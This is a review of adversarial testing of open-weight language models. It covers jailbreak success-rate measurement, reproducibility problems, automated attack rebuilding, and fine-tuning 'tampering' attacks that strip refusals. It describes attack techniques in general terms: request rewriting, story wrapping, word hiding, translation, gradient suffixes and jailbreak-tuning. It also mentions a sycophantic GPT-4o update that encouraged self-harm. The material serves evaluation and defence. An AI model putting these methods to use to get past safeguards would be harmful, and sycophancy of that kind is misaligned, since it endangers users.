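# Reproducible adversarial testing and community review of open-weight language models

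## What open weights change about adversarial testing

Anyone can download an open-weight language model and run it on their own hardware. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Developers train both kinds to refuse certain requests, such as for help building weapons or breaking into computers. In an adversarial evaluation, a tester tries to get past those refusals, or to make the model behave harmfully in some other way, as a hostile user would. Outsiders can test a closed model only in the form its developer offers, and only while the developer keeps offering it. With an open-weight model, they can run the attack on their own machines and then share the whole test with anyone who wants to check it.

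### What is in the download

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the parameters that represent a model's knowledge. In early November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each.

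*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight if its developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the fragments the model works with), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. Developers of these models usually withhold the training data and code, as Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, even though people often call the models "open source". According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted came with a full recipe for its training data. Outsiders can therefore measure what an open-weight model does much more easily than they can explain why it does it.

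Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. The earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes even in its compact native format, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Only people who have a lot of expensive hardware, or can afford to rent it, can check models of that size.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which slightly adjusts the model's weights to produce some new behaviour. Developers use it to teach refusal, training the model on harmful requests until it reliably declines them. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, not in a readable list of forbidden topics, so every copy of the model has it, and more fine-tuning can weaken it.

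Filters and account monitoring operate outside the main model. A classifier, typically a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, may check the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. Staff may also watch accounts for signs of misuse and ban some of them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says that monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on the developer controlling access to the model, while refusal training does not.

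Testers can evaluate a closed model separately from its system-level safeguards. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran American closed models with these safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. The public versions of those models keep the safeguards on, so a refusal rate for a closed model means little unless the tester states whether they were on during the test.

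### What a developer gives up, and what a tester gains

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who have a model's weights can choose not to run a filter shipped with them, and can also alter the model itself. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can realistically hope only to make this onerous. Altered copies are already common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", slang for a model whose refusals someone has removed.

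Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped distributing the files. Users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

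Open weights also remove central monitoring. The developer of a closed model can see attacks, ban the accounts behind them and use the records to improve its defences. Nobody has comparable records for a model that runs on thousands of private machines. Deliberate testing is therefore more important, because it has to supply evidence that the developer of a closed model would get from ordinary use.

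Safety testing of open models still seems worthwhile, although Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that their safeguards are "effectively meaningless". Many people run the model unaltered, and for them its refusals still matter. Some protections also don't rely on refusals. For instance, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less for a user to extract, although Casper and colleagues report mixed results for that approach. But testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on what a determined holder of the weights could get out of the model, so testers have to attack altered copies as well.

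The difference in safeguards also complicates comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for the closed-model developer Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple attacks often worked on a Chinese open-weight competitor and failed on safeguarded Claude models. Their comparison shows more about what an attacker can get today than about whose refusal training is better.

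In exchange, the tester gets a model that does not change. With closed models, a developer may change the system behind a product without changing its name, sometimes without an announcement, which Michaelov and colleagues call the "versioning problem". They cite a benchmark on recognising prime numbers, where the scores of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions that OpenAI served in June 2023 differed by as much as 60% from those of the March versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison. Closed services also tend to add hidden instructions and undocumented filters, so an outsider who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model itself or from these additions.

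How much open weights matter depends on the claim. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model as sufficient for an existence proof. For example, one recorded success is enough to show that a jailbreak (a prompt, or series of prompts, that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse) can work. But a tester who wants to publish a success rate or rank two models needs to know that every attempt ran on the same system.

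Open weights let researchers keep a fixed copy of a model, but the developer can still replace the files on a download page or take the page down. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record the date and source of the download and, if they can, to store a copy.

The fact that released weights stay fixed also matters in a current policy dispute. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that open models let people discover and fix vulnerabilities. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The companies have a good case on discovering vulnerabilities but a weaker one on fixing them, because a developer can repair the next release but not the copies people have already downloaded.

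### From a model file to a percentage

The usual result of an adversarial evaluation is an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, according to a stated scoring rule. A judge applies the rule. The judge may be a person, a keyword check or another language model, and it decides whether each answer counts as harmful. If a tester sends *n* requests and makes *k* attempts at each, one common version of the rate is

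$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le k} J(x_i, y_{ij})$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the answer to request $x_i$ on attempt $j$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge calls that answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The "max" means that a single harmful answer in *k* attempts is enough for the request to count.

The result of an adversarial test depends on many decisions, starting with which file to test. Suppose a tester wants to know how well Heron, an imaginary open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, resists one known jailbreak. The developer's 16-bit version takes about 16 gigabytes, and a volunteer has posted a 4-bit version that fits on a laptop. Storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization) rounds them and can change how the model behaves, so she chooses the original. She records where and when she got it, along with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that will almost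 certainly differ if anyone alters the file.

The tester then chooses the settings. She leaves out the system prompt that Heron's developer recommends, a block of standing instructions placed before whatever the user types. The model produces only probabilities for the next fragment of text, so she must also choose a decoding rule for picking one. She samples at random according to those probabilities because a lot of ordinary software does. Always picking the most likely fragment would give much the same answer every time. She also caps the length of each answer, which may cut some off before they get to anything harmful.

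She takes 200 harmful requests from a public collection. Without the jailbreak, Heron gives a harmful answer to 4 of them, or 2%. If she didn't measure this baseline, she might credit the attack with answers the model would have given anyway. With the jailbreak, she makes five attempts at each request and collects 1,000 answers. She uses a second language model as the judge and instructs it to mark an answer as harmful only if it contains usable help, not merely because it fails to refuse.

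The judge marks 130 of the 1,000 answers as harmful, and they fall on 62 of the 200 requests. For another 10 requests, it returns nothing readable on any attempt. The attack success rate is 13% per answer, or 31% per request if one success in five attempts is enough. If she drops those 10 requests instead of counting them as failures, the per-request rate is 62 out of 190, or 33%. She publishes 31%, which has a conventional 95% margin of error of about six points either way with only 200 requests. She could honestly report any of these figures, but a reader who sees "31%" next to somebody else's "13%" could easily think that one model is much safer than another, even though both numbers can come from the same records.

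### Repeating, reproducing, confirming

People use the word "reproducible" for several different kinds of check on a figure like that 31%.

To repeat a run, a second tester uses the same code and data, here the same Heron files, requests, settings and judge, and should get 62 requests or close to it. An exact match is hard to get because sampling involves chance, and Michaelov and colleagues list hardware, software versions and quantization as further sources of variation. A close match rules out a typing error or an invented number. It is not evidence that the judge was accurate, because an inaccurate judge will make the same mistakes the second time.

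Reproducing a result means writing new code from the published description of the method. If the new code gives a different result, either one of the two programs has a bug or the description left out a choice that mattered, such as the system prompt. Reproduction takes more work than rerunning the original code, but it tests the description as well as the result.

Confirming a conclusion means reaching it by a different method. For example, another group collects new requests, uses human judges, and tests whether Heron is still vulnerable to this type of jailbreak. If it is, they have confirmed the conclusion, even if their percentage differs from 31%.

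Repeating a test is the most fragile of these with a closed model, because it requires the exact version the first tester used. Confirmation can still work if the claim is broad enough to cover whichever version the developer is serving at the time.

### How close open models are to closed ones

Public tests of open models are of more interest because those models are months, rather than years, behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. He takes a model's score on an index built by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for comparisons over time, finds the first day on which a public closed model scored at least as high, and counts the days since. The count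 grows even when no model changes, so Kimi's lag had risen from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the best models in existence.

Estimates disagree more on computer attack skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated about four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. AISI found a similar spread in its own tests of the earlier GLM-5.2, which trailed by four months on short, narrow tasks and by just under seven on a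 long simulated attack on a company network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The four-month gap is below the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025, and the network gap is at the low end of that range.

The measured gap between open and closed models can depend as much on the benchmark as on the models compared. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A plausible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in November 2026 so that developers cannot train on most of it. Before the change, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) listed Kimi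 at 55 points and the leading closed model at 58. Afterwards, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed Kimi at 47 and the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Kimi's drop presumably comes from the new index, and the rest of the increase in the gap from a stronger competitor. The same article cites an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and American developers make it harder to train new models on their models' outputs.

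## Reproducing attacks made through prompts

In a prompt attack, the tester changes only the text that a model receives and leaves the released weights unchanged. Published success rates for these attacks can be hard to reproduce, although this should be the easiest kind of adversarial test to repeat, since a second tester needs only the same model and the same text. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, rebuilt known attacks for MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks, and could not match some of the rates in the original papers. They suggest several reasons: papers define success differently, newer models may resist older attacks better, and an attack tuned on one model often works less well on others.

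### What the protocol has to fix

A second tester can expect to get the same attack success rate only if the protocol fixes the exact model version, the system prompt and chat template, the test questions, the attack code and its defaults, the number of tries, the decoding settings, the judge, and the stopping rule.

A model's name is not enough to identify the version, since developers can change closed models without announcing it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that some of these changes are responses to new attacks. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe one such attack in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. It worked on several large closed models, and some of them became resistant to it soon after it was published. Outsiders still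 can't tell whether the developers made the models more robust or just blocked that attack. Open weights solve the problem of changing versions only for testers who keep their own copy. MLCommons ran its open-weight models through a hosting company and lost two of the ten it had selected when the company changed its catalogue.

A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation before the model reads it. It marks where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and where the answer should start. Users never see it, and different software packages may use different templates for the same model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such details matter by running one attack on one open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in six setups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack searches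 for text to add to the request, using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. A filter discards any text that a real user could not send.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Template from Meta (the developer), system message, strict filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| The same, but with the template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
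| The same as the first, but with the filter from a popular attack package | 78% |
| The same as the first, but allowing unusual characters | 73% |
| The same as the first, but with weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| The same as the first, but with no system message | 47% |

A paper that reported only "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct" and the name of the attack could therefore have found anything from 47% to 85%.

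The test questions add both noise and bias. Most public collections contain between 100 and 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only some of them to save money. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used as few as 40, often with little or no explanation of the selection. Even when an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Results vary further if a second tester draws a different subset. A model may also look safer than it is if its developer trained it on the same collection or a similar one.

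Attack code usually has adjustable settings, and researchers tend to report results from the settings that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. They combined three instruction templates with three search depths and ran all nine versions on the open-weight Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 69% of requests, but the average across the nine versions was 39.7%. At least one version succeeded on 88% of requests, because different versions succeeded on different requests. A researcher who tunes a new attack carefully but runs an older one with default settings is likely to make the new one look better than it is.

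The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared a rewriting attack with one that wraps the request in a story. On the open-weight Vicuna-7B, the rewriting attack scored 64% and the story attack 32%. They then allowed the story attack five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The story attack then scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The second test also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of tries alone.

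Decoding settings can also change the results of an attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 requests at a range of temperatures (the temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). The average success rate on a single try barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but at higher temperatures more requests succeeded some of the time instead of always or never, which makes extra tries more useful. Beyer and colleagues note that most researchers in this field still have the model pick the most likely word every time. Ordinary chatbots sample at random instead, so a model that looks safe in these tests may still give harmful answers in use. The maximum answer length also affects the success rate, so it belongs in the protocol too.

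The choice of judge can affect an attack's score more than everything else on the list. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, attacks that translate the request into a less widely spoken language scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with one that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was.

The stopping rule determines which answers the judge can score. Some attacks stop as soon as their own internal judge reports a success, so a different internal judge produces a different set of answers. Others use their whole budget. The rewriting attack in the same study could collect up to 25 answers per request, but the testers based the final result on only the last answer from each of its five searches. Another tester could run the same attack, score every answer, and get a higher success rate.

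### Rebuilding attacks from papers

Papers often leave out some of these settings, so anyone rerunning the attack has to work out what they were. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (*Jailbreak Foundry*, 2026) automated this work with a system that reads a paper about a jailbreak and writes a software module to carry out the attack. Writing the module takes 28 minutes on average and doesn't require a human programmer.

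The system first converts the paper to plain text and looks for any code that its authors released. It then uses three language models to reproduce the attack. The planner, Gemini 3 Pro, writes a specification that lists the steps of the attack in order, the wording of its templates, and every parameter with its default. The coder, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, turns the specification into a module and patches it until it runs. The auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the module with the specification line by line, without running it. It rejects the module if a step is missing, a default is wrong, or the coder has added something undocumented that changes the attack. The coder then revises the module and the auditor checks it again, until the auditor accepts it or they reach the limit on rounds. A module can therefore go forward with known faults.

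Next, the system runs the module under the paper's settings, with the same questions, target model and attack parameters and, where feasible, the same judge. If the new success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the paper's, a separate coding agent gets one chance to find the cause and repair the module, and the system repeats the test.

The auditor works mainly from the specification, not the paper, so it can miss the planner's mistakes. Fang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is a real weakness. When they replaced the planner with a different model, Kimi K2.5, the success rate of their most complex test attack fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. Removing the auditor lowered the success rates of three test attacks by 2, 5 and 16 points. They ran each variant only once per attack, so the smaller differences may be chance, but a drop of 54 points is hard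 to explain that way.

### How close the rebuilt attacks came

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with the help of the original authors' code and eight from the text alone. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers reported. Fourteen scored higher than in their papers, 14 scored lower and two matched exactly. The average difference is close to zero mostly because the errors cancel out, so it overstates how closely the individual results agree.

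The mean absolute gap ignores the direction of each error, so it better measures how far off a typical result was. Fang and colleagues put it at 5.7 points. Three of the gaps in their table do not match the success rates printed beside them, and recalculating from the rates gives 5.9. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the paper's success rate, and six differed from it by more than ten.

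Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. With 100 requests, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. Gaps of 16 or 20 points are more likely to reflect a real difference in the attack, the target model or the judge.

The repair pass also pushed the average up. Only attacks that scored too low were eligible for it, and the system kept a repaired module only if it scored at least as high as the old one. Nobody re-examined the attack that scored 20 points too high. Six attacks went through the repair, which cut their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. This raised the mean error across all 30 attacks by almost two points, from about −1.5 to +0.26. A mean error of −1.5 would still be small. But the system repaired those modules because they had missed a known target, so a match after the repair is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt.

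A reproduction also fails if its score is too far above the paper's. The attack with the +20 gap hides key words in the request and has the model work them out. Fang and colleagues attribute the higher score partly to their module's stronger retries and more consistent choice of which word to hide. If they are right, their version is a better attack than the original, which makes it useful for testing models but not a faithful copy.

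All 30 matched runs targeted closed models, which makes the results harder to apply to open-weight models. This was partly because Fang and colleagues picked the newest GPT model whenever a paper offered a choice. The companies may have changed those models since the original tests, so some of the gaps may come from changes in the target model rather than from the module. For three attacks, Fang and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge where the original paper had used people.

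To find out how much the original code helps, Fang and colleagues built five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers themselves reported 77.0%. The code made the attacks stronger but brought the average only slightly closer to the published result, from 10.5 points below it to 9.3 points above. The benefit ranged from about five points for simple attacks to almost 49 for a complicated one that runs over several turns of conversation. The average benefit for other attacks is probably smaller, because the researchers chose these five partly for including the largest overshoots among the 30.

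All 30 attacks together show the same pattern. By the rates in their table, the eight attacks built from text alone averaged about 4.5 points below the figures in the original papers, and the 22 built with code averaged about two points above. The mean absolute gap was larger with code, at 6.2 points against 5.2 without.

Reading the code is a more direct check on whether a copy is faithful. Fang and colleagues compared four of their modules with the original programs by hand and found the main steps intact in all four. One of these modules had scored 13.5 points higher than its paper reported, even though the only differences they found were minor, such as a fixed temperature where the original picked one at random for each call.

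### One setup for every model

A tester who wants to match a paper's number has to copy the paper's whole procedure, including an odd choice of judge. If she wants to compare models, she has to give them all the same test, even if no paper has ever used it.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the estimates must be accurate. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Comparing one attack's best result in many tries with another's result on a single try is the same kind of mistake, even if both numbers can be reproduced exactly.

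Shared benchmarks were an early attempt to deal with this. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, gave researchers common sets of harmful requests and standard ways to score the answers. HarmBench focused on comparing automated attacks and scored answers with a specially trained classifier. JailbreakBench put more emphasis on reproducibility. It standardized assumptions about the attacker's access and required people who submitted attacks to release them openly. Neither benchmark could easily keep up with new attacks, because engineers had to add each one by hand, which Fang and colleagues say typically took weeks or months.

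Their own system can add attacks much faster. After the matched runs, they tested all 30 attacks on ten models, four of them open-weight, using the same questions and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b resisted attacks best. The average attack success rate against it was 9%, and half of the attacks never worked. However, one attack that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it step by step succeeded against it 82% of the time. The average success rate against Qwen3-14B, another open-weight model, was 71%. One attack succeeded on every request with Qwen3-14B and on none with gpt-oss-120b, so a tester who used only that attack would have greatly overestimated the difference between the two models.

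Even in these common runs, each attack was run with the budget from its own paper, so the results are more reliable for comparing the models' resistance than the attacks' efficiency. Some of the most successful attacks also used far more text per request than others that did almost as well.

Testing models with the same setup can still be unfair to one of them. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then in versions reworked by known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. After the run, they noticed that they had used one of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B, to help write the prompts for one attack and, along with other models, to choose attack settings. This overlap may have made the model look less robust than it is. Outsiders would have struggled to discover it because MLCommons withholds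 its attack code.

### Tracking effort and repeating a run exactly

Jailbreak Foundry handles only attacks that work without the model's gradients. Attacks that use gradients require access to the weights, and they make it harder to decide what counts as an equal budget. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a common gradient attack with default settings uses 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) for each request, then samples one answer. A common rewriting attack may sample 60 answers from the target but uses only about 60,000 passes, not counting the judge. The gradient attack uses about four times as many passes, so it has the larger budget unless the tester counts answers instead.

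*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, measures the effort of every attack by the number of queries, the time taken and the number of arithmetic operations. It also separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling answers to it. This distinction matters because thousands of similar requests might get an attacker blocked on a closed service but would go unnoticed on a private machine.

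The toolbox is also meant to make runs repeatable. Some chat templates insert the current date, so the same program can send a slightly different prompt the next day. *AdversariaLLM* therefore saves all the settings and, at every step, the complete sequence of tokens, or text fragments. A second tester can then see exactly what the model received.

The same prompt can produce different answers, even if the model always picks the most likely token. Software usually processes several prompts together to save time, and this can change the output when the prompts have different lengths. When a standard program ran Llama 3.1 8B this way, the first 256 tokens matched those from a one-at-a-time run only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the toolbox's replacement. Results can also vary between kinds of hardware.

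The toolbox's developers also corrected a mistake in how earlier programs checked gradient attacks. These attacks search directly for sequences of tokens, and some of the sequences they find cannot come from any text that a user could type. Older programs checked the added text by itself and missed cases where its first or last characters would merge with the text next to it. The new check examines the whole conversation, and it rejected additional sequences in 94% of 3,000 runs. Together with other fixes to token handling, it raised one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B by up to 28%. The model, questions and attack algorithm did not change, so a model that looked robust with the older programs may have scored well partly because of their bugs.

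### The case for accessible models and shared leaderboards

Schwinn and colleagues argue that academic researchers should spend less effort on breaking the newest closed models and more on results that others can check. They point to the history of image classifiers, where later researchers broke more than 50 published defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Public leaderboards with fixed rules helped because everyone had to test in the same way.

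They want the same for language models. Researchers would work mainly with open models, including small ones with around 7 billion parameters, which nobody yet knows how to make robust. Reviewers would discourage attacks that have no public code or aren't part of a standard framework. Where closed models are important, their developers would give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period.

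Schwinn and colleagues expected few outsiders to recheck language-model defences, because good attacks take so much computing power and human effort. Jailbreak Foundry can rebuild an attack that needs only text in half an hour, which weakens that prediction for such attacks. It does not reduce the cost of running very large models.

The main objection, which the benchmark papers also discuss, is that simplified benchmarks may diverge from real threats. Attackers of deployed systems must also get past filters and account monitoring. People have also found weaknesses that automated attacks missed, sometimes by rewording a request politely. The objection is weaker for open-weight models because their users can leave the filters off. Testing the model alone is then close to what an attacker would face, as long as the attacker doesn't change the weights.

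## Testing models after their weights have been altered

A test of the released version of an open-weight model understates what a hostile user could get from it, because refusal training mostly changes whether the model answers and removes little of the information it learned. A little more training can remove the refusals without removing that information. Researchers call such changes tampering, a term that also covers changes to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

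### Before and after the safeguards come off

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much the released version hides. They score a model's "effective dangerous capability" as the product of two rates:

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The questions look harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is *E* after the tester removes the safeguards minus *E* before.

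In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% before removal and as high as 95% after. Multiplying accuracy by compliance would give the smallest model a score of 0.03 and the largest 0.04 at 5% compliance, compared with 0.52 and 0.81 at 95%. A tester who examined only the released versions would see almost no difference between the two models, even though the larger one is much more dangerous if misused. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between scores before and after removal widened with model size in both families they tested.

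The product of compliance rate and multiple-choice accuracy is only a rough proxy, because a model that complies with a hard request may get the answer wrong more often than its multiple-choice score suggests. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score 0.25. Retraining also lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, a loss that the multiple-choice test did not show.

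Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has since done this with its gpt-oss models.

Tests that use only prompts can miss much of the knowledge a model retains after its developer has tried to remove it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, took a Llama model that answered 70% of hazardous biology questions correctly and tried to remove this knowledge using eight methods. After the most successful method, the model answered 26% correctly, about the same as guessing. The best of five prompt attacks raised this to 28%, while the best of six tampering attacks raised it to 66%. None of the tampering attacks that retrained the model took more than 16 updates of its weights.

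### Writing the test as a search

One tampering attack is not enough either, because a determined user will try several and keep whichever works best. The tester needs to find the worst result that such a user could reach with given resources:

$$H^{*}(M,B)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A},\; s\in\mathcal{S}_a(B)} H(M_{a,s}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad U(M_{a,s})\ \ge\ 0.9\,U(M)$$

Here $M$ is the released model, and $a$ is an attack from the suite $\mathcal{A}$. The budget $B$ may limit training steps, training examples, computing time and the number of settings the tester tries. $\mathcal{S}_a(B)$ is the set of all settings of attack $a$ that fit within the budget. Running the attack with one of these settings, $s$, produces the altered model $M_{a,s}$. $H$ is a model's harmfulness, averaged over a set of harmful requests, and $U$ is its score on a test of ordinary capability. The condition on the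 right excludes altered models that have lost more than a tenth of the original capability score.

Suppose a tester makes three altered copies of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, which originally scores 50% on the capability test. The copies have harmfulness scores of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93, and capability scores of 49%, 46% and 21%. The minimum capability score is 45%, so she throws out the third copy and reports 0.80, the higher of the two remaining harmfulness scores.

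### Nine attacks on 21 models

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran this kind of search on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their suite has nine attacks:

- Two retrain the model on harmful examples. One adjusts all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on.
- One does the same in a language other than English.
- Three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model to give in to a particular kind of jailbreak.
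- Two retrain it on harmless text, with and without LoRA, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident.
- One leaves the weights alone and manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt.

They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests with a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A high score requires a specific and convincing answer. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, with ten options per question.

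For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials, using a search program to choose each trial's settings based on earlier results. After each attack, they measured the model's harmfulness and capability. They discarded trials that broke the capability limit and kept the most harmful of the rest. The search program optimized only for harmfulness, so it could use up trials on settings that the limit would later rule out. The exception was the attack on internal representations, which they ran without a search because a single run takes seven to eight times the computing resources of a retraining attack. This attack had fairly mild effects on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it might have been more effective with the same 40 trials.

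Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores ran from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful retraining averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker would lose little by using LoRA, which takes less compute. Even retraining on harmless text left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average score of 0.35.

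The 0.74 figure is based on scores from one judge, GPT-4o-mini. When Hossain and colleagues scored the same attacks with a smaller judge that runs locally, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under deliberate attacks was 0.76 instead of 0.85.

A lower score does not necessarily mean stronger safeguards. Under deliberate attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time, respectively). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

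Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to be harder to misuse. Most did no better than the ordinary version. CRL, a defence that changes how the model represents harmful requests, lowered the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87. It had a larger effect on the average score after retraining on harmless text, which fell from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR, which simulates harmful retraining during safety training and teaches the model to withstand it, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the most of the five.

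Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models, and none of the 21 resulting models withstood the full suite while keeping its capability. They used the default settings from the original papers, which may not have suited every model. With two of the defences, the Llama models' capability fell from around 40% to below 10%. For one of these, ordinary training on the same data caused a similar drop, so the defence itself may not be the cause.

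### Why the capability limit matters

Without the limit, a search for the highest harmfulness score can end with a broken model. When Hossain and colleagues retrained all the weights of Qwen3-8B and kept the most harmful result, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, where guessing would give about 10%. Such a model might agree to every request but still be of little use to someone who needs correct instructions, so reporting its harmfulness score would exaggerate the danger.

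Defences can also damage a model. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from the answer format, because 22% of the model's answers lacked the letter that the prompt required. A more lenient grader raised the score to 24%, which is still a large loss.

The formula does not penalise this loss, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one, not with the original. An attacked copy of the TAR model needs to score only about 16% to pass. Many users would choose a different model over one that had lost more than half its score. Testers should therefore report how much a defence lowers the model's score before the attack, as well as what it prevents afterwards.

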